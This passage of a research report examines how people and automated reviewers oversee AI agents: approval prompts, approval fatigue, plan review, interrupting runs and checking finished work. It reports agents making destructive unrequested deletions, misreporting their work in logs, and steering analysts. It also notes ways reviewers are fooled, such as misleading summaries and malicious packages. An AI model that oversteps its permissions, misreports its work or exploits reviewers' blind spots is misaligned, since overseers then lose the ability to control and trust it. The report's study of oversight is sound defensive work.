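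A separate model can also judge whether to ask, although it can be wrong too. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, tested models on 1,436 agent actions, most of them from real, self-hosted business software. For each action, a model had to run it, ask the user or refuse. Small open models ran more than 56% of the actions they should have asked about. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, asked about only 3.7% of the actions it should have run, but it ran more than 57% of those it should have asked about. The strongest models in the test, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose correctly 70 to 73% of the time.

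Chen and colleagues trained a small model for this task, and it kept both kinds of error low. An operator can adjust it with one threshold, much like those in LookOut. At one setting, the model asks needlessly about at most 5% of the actions it should run. At another, it wrongly runs at most 5% of the actions it should ask about. Its training data was of the same kind as the test data, which gave it an advantage over the other models. About a third of the test actions called for a question, far more than in most ordinary work. If only four of 200 daily actions called for one, a 5% rate of needless questions would add about ten more a day.

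Random sampling is a poor way to stop rare harm. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and a company checks 2% of the 200 daily actions, it will find a harmful one about once in 2,500 days, or nearly seven years. Sampling is better at detecting common faults. If 1% of actions contain an error, the same four daily checks will find one about every 25 days. Sampling can also reveal problems that the other triggers miss, because it selects actions independently of them.

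Companies can combine triggers into risk tiers like those AWS recommends. Recent guidance on managing agents favours matching human oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable.

That proof can take a long time. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in N actions is harmful, a company needs about 3 × N harmless actions in a row. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless actions, or 150 days at 200 a day. The riskiest actions are also the rarest. If an agent takes only four of them a day, showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 is harmful would take about 750 days. Someone must also be able to notice any harm, and the company has to restart the count when the model or task changes.

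## What people catch when they approve single actions

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that measured how many dangerous commands people catch when they approve actions one at a time. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment, not on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did not run it.

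The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

### Six commands that only people caught

Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people blocked six that the reviewer had allowed. The other figures in the table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
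|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that used both the reviewer and a person, and stopped a command whenever either objected, would have blocked 943 commands. The reviewer alone blocked 937, so having a person also check every prompt would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers did worst on the commands that the automated reviewer also missed. If their misses were unrelated to the reviewer's, they should have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands it allowed. They caught six (5%). A gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 200 such experiments. In the earlier example of 200 actions a day, a person who checks actions after the automated reviewer would prevent about $3.50 of losses a day at a 5% catch rate, instead of about $9, and her time would still cost $67.

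The testers also did worse as their sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic does not report how many testers saw the dangerous command that late, or whether the timing was random.

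### Weak points of the experiment

The head-to-head comparison reports no false block rate. A tester who refused every prompt, or software that blocked everything, would have scored 100%. In March, Anthropic had separately measured its reviewer's false blocks at 0.4% of employees' ordinary tool calls, but it gives no such figure for the testers.

The testers also faced no consequences for approving a wrong deletion, whereas an administrator who did so might have to explain the lost records to customers. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't list the commands either, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

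Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and it published the result to justify making that product the default. Still, the gap is wide enough that a large correction would not close it. If developers working on their own code caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would catch 54%, well short of 89%.

### Approval rates and habits

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August article. In March, Anthropic reported 93%. These rates are weak evidence that nobody reads the prompts, though people often cite them as proof. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a perfectly attentive user who refused only harmful actions would approve 99.99% of all actions. Users who refuse 3% are presumably rejecting many harmless commands because the agent has taken the wrong approach. They also refuse 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so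 they don't approve everything put in front of them.

The 97% covers only the prompts that users had not already disabled through their settings. By June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had a rule nearly as broad, such as one allowing any "python" command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

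In an independent survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of these, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Frequent approval without close review was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who reported none (43%). That gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.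 Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to look less closely when the agents asked for approval.

Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of what an agent has changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier action types, including destructive commands, without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The volunteers reported their own behaviour, and the survey can't show whether either habit causes the other. The team also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because respondents had finished too quickly.

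### Harm in real sessions

The testers never did any damage, so Anthropic also looked at real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic says the rate was lower in auto mode at every severity it tested.

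Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and they may keep manual approval for their most dangerous work. Kunsman, the cloud engineer at Gusto, does this when a session touches production systems. More harm could therefore occur in manual sessions than in others, even if users' attention prevented some of it.

A second problem is that the safety systems may have flagged a larger share of sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, for example if a blocked action counted as a warning sign. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and 63 in each did serious unrequested harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic publishes neither the number of sessions nor the share it flagged in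 each mode, so this possibility cannot be ruled out. It also does not report any human check of the grading.

The comparison is therefore much weaker evidence than the experiment. It still counts against the idea that manual approval makes ordinary use far safer, because a benefit that large should have shown up at least slightly in the figures.

### Outside tests of people and software

No outside group seems to have repeated Anthropic's experiment, but several have tested parts of it. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, describes a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over some 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats, compared with 86% in Anthropic's experiment. But the players knew that threats were coming, and about 34% of the commands were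 threats, many times the share in real work.

The game also recorded how often players blocked safe commands, which Anthropic's comparison does not. Players refused a routine command to clear old build files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands, so some of the vigilance in the game was a general readiness to refuse commands.

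Players caught dangerous commands far more often when the danger was obvious. They missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that wipes a disk, but approved "npm run analyze" 64.7% of the time. That command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze", and in the game the script sent data to an outside address. The game displayed the script in the log just above the prompt, so players could have read it there.

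*Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested the same difficulty on language models that approve commands. It paired each dangerous task with a safe twin that had the same request and command but a harmless tool in the workspace. Models that relied on the text blocked both twins alike. When they used a prediction of the command's effects, they prevented more harm but refused just as many safe commands. They improved on both measures only when given the effects observed when the command ran. A person who reads only the command has the same problem, because the text is the same for both twins.

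Automated review also misses things. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested Claude Code's auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the system let through 81% of the unauthorised actions in 128 such scenarios. Many were file edits, which auto mode's reviewer did not examine. The 89% therefore seems to apply to clearly dangerous commands and doesn't guarantee similar results for doubtful ones. Nobody gave the 128 scenarios to people, so the test can't show whether a person would have done better.

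Controlled studies of people overseeing agents exist outside the AI companies, but they can be very small. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative web pages, had 22 participants. They watched recordings of an agent at work and could pause or skip. Letting the recording play counted as approval.

In a weblog response to Anthropic's results, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that software handles constant approvals better than people do, but he notes that the software reviewer still missed 11% of the commands and asks for independent confirmation. His test case is a malicious software package whose instructions tell an agent to fetch files before it runs the tests. The program that fetches the files also steals the user's data, and he doubts that any reviewer could recognise this from the command.

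### Rare targets and a high threshold

Psychologists who study radiologists and baggage screeners separate two causes of a miss with signal detection theory. Suppose each command gives the person reading it an impression of danger, x. For harmless commands, x follows a bell curve centred on 0, and for dangerous ones a bell curve centred on a higher value, d′, both with a standard deviation of 1. The person blocks a command when x is above a threshold, k. Then

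catch rate = 1 − Φ(k − d′)

false block rate = 1 − Φ(k),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The distance d′ is the person's sensitivity, or ability to tell the two kinds of command apart. People miss dangers when their sensitivity is low, but also when their threshold is high.

A catch rate of 13.6% fixes only the difference between the threshold for refusing, k, and sensitivity, d′, at k − d′ = 1.1. Estimating either one also requires the false block rate, the share of harmless prompts refused, which is missing. If Anthropic's testers refused one harmless prompt in 1,000, their sensitivity was about 2.0. They could distinguish dangerous commands fairly well but nearly always approved, so better incentives might help a great deal. If they refused one in ten, their sensitivity was about 0.2. They could hardly tell dangerous commands from harmless ones and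 would need more information about what a command does.

The best threshold depends on how common danger is and what each mistake costs. Let p again be the share of harmful commands, L the loss from approving one and B the benefit given up by refusing a harmless one. The threshold that minimises the expected cost of mistakes is

k = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)B / (pL)] / d′.

The table shows the result for one person whose sensitivity stays at 2 throughout.

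| Harmful commands | Cost of a miss, relative to a false block | Catch rate | False block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Equal | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 times | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 times | 10% | 0.05% |

Someone who rarely faces danger and has little to lose, such as a tester in a mock project, will therefore approve nearly everything, even if they are competent and careful. The theory predicts that people guarding their own data would catch more than 13.6% and also refuse more harmless commands.

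Experiments confirm that rarity alone makes people miss targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search for a target. When the share of trials containing the target fell from half to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pool such studies and analyse the effect as a shift in threshold. Part of the effect may be a motor habit, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who nearly always answer "nothing there" can start giving that answer too fast. Someone who has just pressed "approve" fifty times could easily do the same.

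In a visual search, the target is on the screen, but the danger in "npm run analyze" lies in another file. An approver can therefore miss it through low sensitivity, even if she is alert and ready to refuse.

### Habit and misplaced trust

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that recurs without consequence. The best recent measurement of it in work with agents comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents submitted to public projects. Between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The reviewers who became most lenient also tended to cut their comments the most.

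A general rise in leniency doesn't explain this, because approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the first half of 2025. The agents' submissions didn't get shorter either. But the agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Anthropic's experiment is stronger on this point. Its planted commands were dangerous by design, so safer commands can't explain why people caught fewer of them late in a session.

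Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Another Anthropic experiment, published in October 2026, measured how far an agent can steer experts. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, 50 analysts used Claude Code to judge whether an invented advice programme for farmers worked. They made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers had secretly told each agent to favour one option, picked at random, and to argue for it without distorting the data.

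The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when about 50% would be expected without influence. Those who had already stated a preference changed it in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, and in 6% when it agreed. In their explanations afterwards, 77% reused the agent's arguments but only 15% credited it. Just over half of those who answered a final questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

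Random assignment makes this good evidence that the agents influenced people's choices, but poor evidence that they caused errors, because both options were defensible. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* adds that the study covered a single task, with agents deliberately set up to take sides. The result is still relevant to approvals, since an agent that asks to delete a folder usually explains why, and its explanation may be the only one the administrator reads.

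### Overseers who lose practice

Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". The more work a machine takes over, the less its operator practises that work and the less she knows about its current state. She is then least prepared for the rare emergency that the company kept her there to handle.

*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), an essay on Anthropic's results, cites a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues. People with an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to announce, while people without one missed 3%. The comparison supports the part of Bainbridge's argument about attention, but it does not test whether people lose skill over months or years. It also suggests a risk with layered checks. People and software judged each command separately in Anthropic's table, but a person who knows that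 a reviewer is backing her up may look less carefully and catch even fewer than 13.6%.

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who delegates her work gets less practice at looking for evidence, doubting claims and solving problems, which are the skills she needs to judge the agent. A newcomer may never acquire them. They also fear a feedback loop in which a company treats approvals as a sign of good work and trains its agents on them, so that tired users teach the agents to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

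Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for lasting loss is suggestive, and includes developers' accounts of tedium and distance from their code, research on other kinds of automation, and early brain measurements of people who wrote essays with a language model. None of it measures whether a year of approving commands makes a person worse at spotting a dangerous one. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by noting that a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent asks its user to authorise actions in a plan already under way.

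Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both the moment of decision and the longer term. Deliberate friction makes the overseer think before she answers. The harness might have the administrator record her own view of "backup_old" before it shows the agent's recommendation, or ask what assumption her approval depends on. Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without an agent, before their attention declines. Training teaches overseers which errors to expect and how to recognize their own fatigue. Regular practice without the agent is meant to preserve the underlying skill, so the administrator would sometimes clear a disk by hand. They also suggest planting known errors, called canaries, to see whether the overseer catches them, and giving her a break or retraining if she doesn't.

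*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried in order to reduce how often people miss rare targets. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not help, nor did having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses, and they also raised false alarms. Making people wait before they can click "approve" is therefore unlikely to help much, although making them reason about the command is a different intervention.

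The threshold formula suggests why canaries might have the same side effect. The person in the third row of the table catches 44% of dangerous commands. If planted commands made up 1% of her prompts and she treated them as real, her best threshold would fall. She would then catch about 85%, but she would also refuse about 17% of harmless commands instead of 1.6%. Results from other fields are mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports a benefit from planted test items, while *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting them did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

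Mitchell and colleagues concede that people tend to dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, and that monitoring an overseer's attention can turn into workplace surveillance.

### Handing single approvals to software

The opposing view is that companies should hand this checkpoint to software instead of trying to repair it. Software doesn't tire, it can check every command in several sessions at once, and it blocked far more of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment than people did. Willison, scalex.dev and the rubber-stamp essay accept some version of this view, though Willison and scalex.dev also want tighter limits on what agents can reach.

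The main risk is that one model reviews actions for very many users. A careless person endangers her own project, but a blind spot in a shared model exposes all its users at once, and an attacker can look for it in private before using it. People are a poor safeguard if they also miss what the model misses, as the six catches among 116 suggest. Narrower permissions and tested backups don't depend on anyone recognising the danger.

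The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Mitchell and colleagues also want automated checks first, related actions grouped into one review, and human attention saved for decisions that need judgement. Kai Zhou at Nuro built a similar prototype. As Vorwerck describes it, a small model approved about 90% of actions by itself and sent anything sensitive to a person. Zhou shelved the prototype when auto mode came out. The camps still disagree about whether a person who sees only a few selected actions, with better information and more practice, would catch enough problems to be worth asking.

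A randomised trial could test whether human approval of single actions is worth repairing. Developers working on their own projects would get ordinary prompts, an automated reviewer alone, or a reviewer that passes a few actions to a person along with their observed effects. A fourth group would add the friction, rotation and practice that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. An outside team would plant dangerous-looking commands that the harness never executes, and would also record refusals of harmless commands. If the fourth group kept a much higher catch rate over several months without refusing much more harmless work, the case for repairing human approval would be strong. If people still caught almost nothing that the reviewer had missed, software should take over single-action approval.

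Such a trial would need about 135 people per group, each shown one planted command, to detect a doubling of the catch rate from 13.6% to 27.2% with 80% power. Measuring actual damage is much harder. If one session in 10,000 ends in serious harm, showing that a new arrangement halves the rate would take about 470,000 sessions per group. Researchers would need a provider's cooperation for that, and preferably access to all sessions, not only the flagged ones.

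## Approving plans, interrupting runs and checking finished work

According to Anthropic's figures, Claude Code users send back 39% of the agent's plans but refuse only 3% of its permission requests. Users can also step in while the agent is running, or check its work afterwards. They can see and change different things at each point, and the evidence that they catch mistakes also varies.

### Rejecting a plan and catching a danger

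Once the administrator has the plan, she can remove a step, add one or restate the goal. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which draws on interviews with software developers, calls this co-planning. Co-planning also includes drafting the plan with the agent and giving the agent part of a solution to start from. One aim is to make later checking easier.

The rate at which users reject plans does not measure how often they catch dangerous ones. A user may reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach, or because reading it reminded her of something she forgot to ask for. Anthropic does not report why users rejected plans, or how many of the rejected plans contained anything dangerous.

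A dangerous step can also remain in a plan after a rejection. Suppose users send back 39% of drafts for reasons unrelated to danger, and the agent changes only what they complained about. They will see an average of 1 / (1 − 0.39) ≈ 1.6 drafts for each one they approve. If the first draft included deleting "backup_old", the approved one will too, so the catch rate would be zero despite the rejections.

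*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a controlled study of plan review with 248 people recruited online. An agent built on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, planned and carried out six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. Three of its plans were correct and three were flawed. About half of the participants could edit the plans, and the rest could only read them.

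Participants who could only read the plans distrusted flawed and correct ones equally often, about 13% of the time on average across tasks, so their sensitivity, as signal detection theory defines it, was close to zero. This comparison is rough because the flawed and correct plans were for different tasks. One flawed plan also led to the right result 78% of the time without human help, so trusting it wasn't unreasonable. But at least 80% of these participants also trusted a plan that never worked. It put two currency trades into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them.

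Editing fixed the currency plan in 10 to 13% of cases, but it also made correct plans worse. When people could edit the three correct plans, the plans' average scores fell from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. Today's agents plan far better than GPT-3.5 did, so there are fewer flaws for people to fix and more good steps that their edits could spoil. But the participants were working on made-up errands, and developers who know their own project should be better at spotting flaws and leaving good steps alone.

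### What a plan leaves out

One of the six tasks was a trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent working alone succeeded only 6% of the time, mostly because it tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. When people could check each step as the agent carried it out, success rose to 23%. Even a perfect review of the plan would not have caught the wrong itinerary, because the agent picked it later.

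A plan describes actions in general terms, so many different commands can fit it. Craig lost his files because of how a cleanup script treated linked folders, a detail that "remove old backups" doesn't specify. A plan for Crane's routine task couldn't have mentioned the access token, because the agent looked for one only after it hit an obstacle. Yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A harness can keep the agent's actions closer to the approved plan by tying permissions to it, so that a deletion outside the folders named in the plan triggers a new request.

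In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied four ways of supervising an agent that operates websites, with 48 people using it on the live web. The agent took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not improve people's chances of stopping such an action to the same degree once it was visible on the screen. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that they needed to make a judgement. Plan approval therefore seems to help mainly by preventing problematic actions, and a user who has approved a good plan still needs some other protection during the run.

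### Interrupting a run

While the agent runs, the administrator can see commands and output as they appear. She can stop the agent, correct it or take over, but she can only change what hasn't happened yet. Suppose the damage takes t seconds, she needs r seconds to recognise it and press stop, and she glances at the screen once every G seconds. If her glances are unrelated to what the agent is doing, her chance of stopping the damage before it is complete is

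(t − r) / G

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With a glance every five minutes and five seconds to react, she would have had about a 1% chance of interrupting the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. For the 103 seconds in which Craig lost his files, the chance is about 33%, and many files would already have gone by the time she stopped it. Both figures assume that she recognises the problem when she sees it.

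Watching an agent constantly would improve the odds of catching a problem but use up the time the agent was meant to save. Most runs are too short for this to matter much. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the stretch of work from when the agent starts to when it next stops, lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest turns, the top 0.1%, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

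One compromise is to require the user's attention only for sensitive activity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a "watch mode" in OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator that requires the user to actively supervise the agent on sensitive sites such as email.

Even attentive people miss things. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, the small study of manipulative web pages, supervision helped, largely because participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. However, eight of the 22 participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live page, often missing actions because the page changed so fast. Concentrating on the agent also made them less aware of the manipulative designs.

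### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's study also found that experienced users used full automatic approval more often than newer users and interrupted the agent more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced ones. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, before Anthropic released auto mode, so sessions with full automatic approval had no automated reviewer in the user's place.

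Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and step in when needed. That may be right, but the shift towards automatic approval could produce the same numbers by itself. Suppose people interrupt 21% of turns when the agent runs without approvals and 1% when they approve each action, since they can then simply refuse. If sessions of both kinds have the same number of turns, new users would interrupt

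0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%

of turns, and experienced users

0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 1% = 9%.

Nobody in this example supervises either kind of session more closely than before. Anthropic does not publish separate interruption rates for the two kinds, so its data can't settle the question. The experienced users in these figures had also signed up since mid-September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in those few months was an unusually heavy user and may have worked differently from the start.

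The reasons for stopping are more informative. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists the most common ones from Anthropic's study.

| Why Claude stopped itself | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
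| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Preventing harm is not among the listed reasons for interrupting, although some corrections may have prevented it. If the same shares hold for experienced users, those users corrected the agent or gave it missing context in about 3% of turns. Most interruptions therefore seem to be routine guidance, which makes the interruption rate a poor measure of safety.

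On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These stops have an advantage over interruptions because they don't require the user to be watching. But only about one in nine was a request for approval, and an agent that often asks which approach to take may still delete a folder it wrongly considers safe to delete. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments and ask unnecessary questions.

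In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls, from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would take one or two irreversible ones, few enough for a person to examine each carefully. But the rate varies widely with the kind of work. Close to half of the calls came from software engineering, and an agent that emails customers would take irreversible actions far more often. Another limitation is that Claude classified the calls, and it could see little of the systems around them. It estimated that humans were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

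According to Anthropic's later figures, nearly half of command-line users had a rule allowing shell commands without a prompt by June 2026, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some 62% of users had either switched all prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

These figures show that users check less before the agent acts and correct it somewhat more while it works. They don't show that supervision has improved, because none of them connects users' habits to the damage that followed. Inside Anthropic, Claude's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, but better models could explain both changes.

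People who click "don't ask again" don't necessarily watch the agent instead. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 30.8% of survey respondents reviewed changes step by step, and participants tended to supervise the agent less closely as their confidence in it grew. Several interviewees often skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because there was too much of it.

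### Checking finished work

After a run, the administrator can take her time to review the work. She sees the result, the agent's summary and usually a trace, which records the agent's steps. She can refuse to use the result or have the agent redo the work, but she can't reverse whatever took effect outside the system.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in this way, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent browses the web. In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and chose how to check the results. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published counts.

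| Task | Wrong results among completed attempts | Plausible error rate | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 | 2–44% | The agent's log listed an item that was not in the cart |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | 24–76% | The agent did not scroll to the relevant section |
| Compare an aquarium's annual passes with day tickets | 10 of 12 | 55–95% | The agent guessed a child's price it could not find |

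These errors got through even though participants could edit the plan, take over the browser during the run and approve irreversible actions, as well as check the final result. In the pizza task, one participant who had added two side dishes to the order believed the log, which listed three items, although the open browser showed only two. In six attempts, the agent guessed the child's price at the aquarium. Only three of the participants in those attempts noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

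The second study compared three shorter displays that the researchers prepared by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the specification. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Each display came with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect differences in how hard the errors were to find.

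### A faster check that found no more errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full trace, so that clicking a requirement led to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, with about five minutes per answer. They used the ordinary display for four answers and the new one for the other four.

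The results are given as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results (the standard deviation), with a small correction for sample size. Participants who found an error took 270.8 seconds on average with the old display and 229.6 with the new one. The standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds and the correction factor 0.97, so

g = 0.97 × (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 ≈ −0.65.

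By convention, values around 0.2 are small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and the minus sign here means less time.

| Measure | Old display | New display | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when the participant found the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when the participant missed the error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

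The difference in accuracy is 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new display, compared with 35 with the other. Based on the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the two extra correct judgements came from sound answers that they no longer rejected. With the new display, they also felt surer about the errors they missed.

This sample is too small to establish much about the new display, which could be noticeably better or worse than the old one at revealing errors. Two of the three intervals include zero, and the third only just excludes it. The intervals for time and confidence are also too narrow, because the calculations treat several judgements from the same person as if they came from different people. Detecting a rise in the catch rate from 54% to 80% with 80% power would require at least 47 wrong answers per display, about twice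 as many as this study had. It is much safer to conclude that people miss many errors, since they did so in all three studies.

The higher confidence plausibly came from the new display, which put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's own trace recorded as met. If the trace was wrong, the reviewer still saw a tick, which made the agent's mistake easier to read and more convincing.

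### What a reviewer needs

Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, the Social Science Research Council lists four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must know what the system can do, see enough of its actions, have real control over it, and intervene in time. The failures described so far suggest how these conditions apply to a single request. The example below, whose details are invented, shows two ways to ask the administrator about "backup_old".

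| | Based on the agent's account | Based on the system itself |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Clean up old backups" | Permanently delete the folder "backup_old" from the live server |
| Effect | "Frees 200 GB" | Removes 31,000 files, including customer records; the newest changed yesterday |
| Assumptions | None listed | The agent assumes that another copy exists; a search of the backup system found none |
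| Choices | Yes or no | Refuse, move to a holding folder, or take over |

The exact action and its effect come first because an agent that is mistaken about an action can also describe it wrongly. The participant who trusted the log needed to see the cart, just as anyone approving Crane's deletion would have needed the volume's real name. Attackers can also exploit reviewers' reliance on descriptions. The Singapore Consensus cites a Google DeepMind warning about attacks that show reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

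Assumptions need to be reported separately because a record of actions doesn't reveal them. In the aquarium trace, only a careful reader could tell that the agent had made up a price. Listing every assumption would bury the important ones, so a person or a software monitor has to select them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for such monitors. It tests whether they can find important choices that the agent never brought to the user's attention, and point to evidence that the user can check.

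A reviewer also needs time. In the third Magentic-UI study, half the answers were wrong, and participants missed nearly half of those despite spending almost four minutes on each answer. They would probably have missed a larger share if errors had been rarer. The earlier assumption of a 50% catch rate in two minutes therefore looks optimistic. At four minutes each, reviewing 200 actions would take over 13 hours, but reviewing only the four riskiest would take 16 minutes. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that designers decide in advance which form of oversight applies to payments, deletions, passwords, permission changes and outgoing messages, since these don't all need the same one.

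Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse, and preferably to propose or make changes. Some Magentic-UI users wanted to propose an alternative when the system offered them only approval or rejection. Amazon's Bedrock Agents allows changes by handing control back to a person, who can edit the details of an action before it runs. Refusing must also be a practical option. If the administrator has no other way to free disk space and her manager expects the disk to be clear by noon, she will find it hard to say no.

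### Adding a second reviewer

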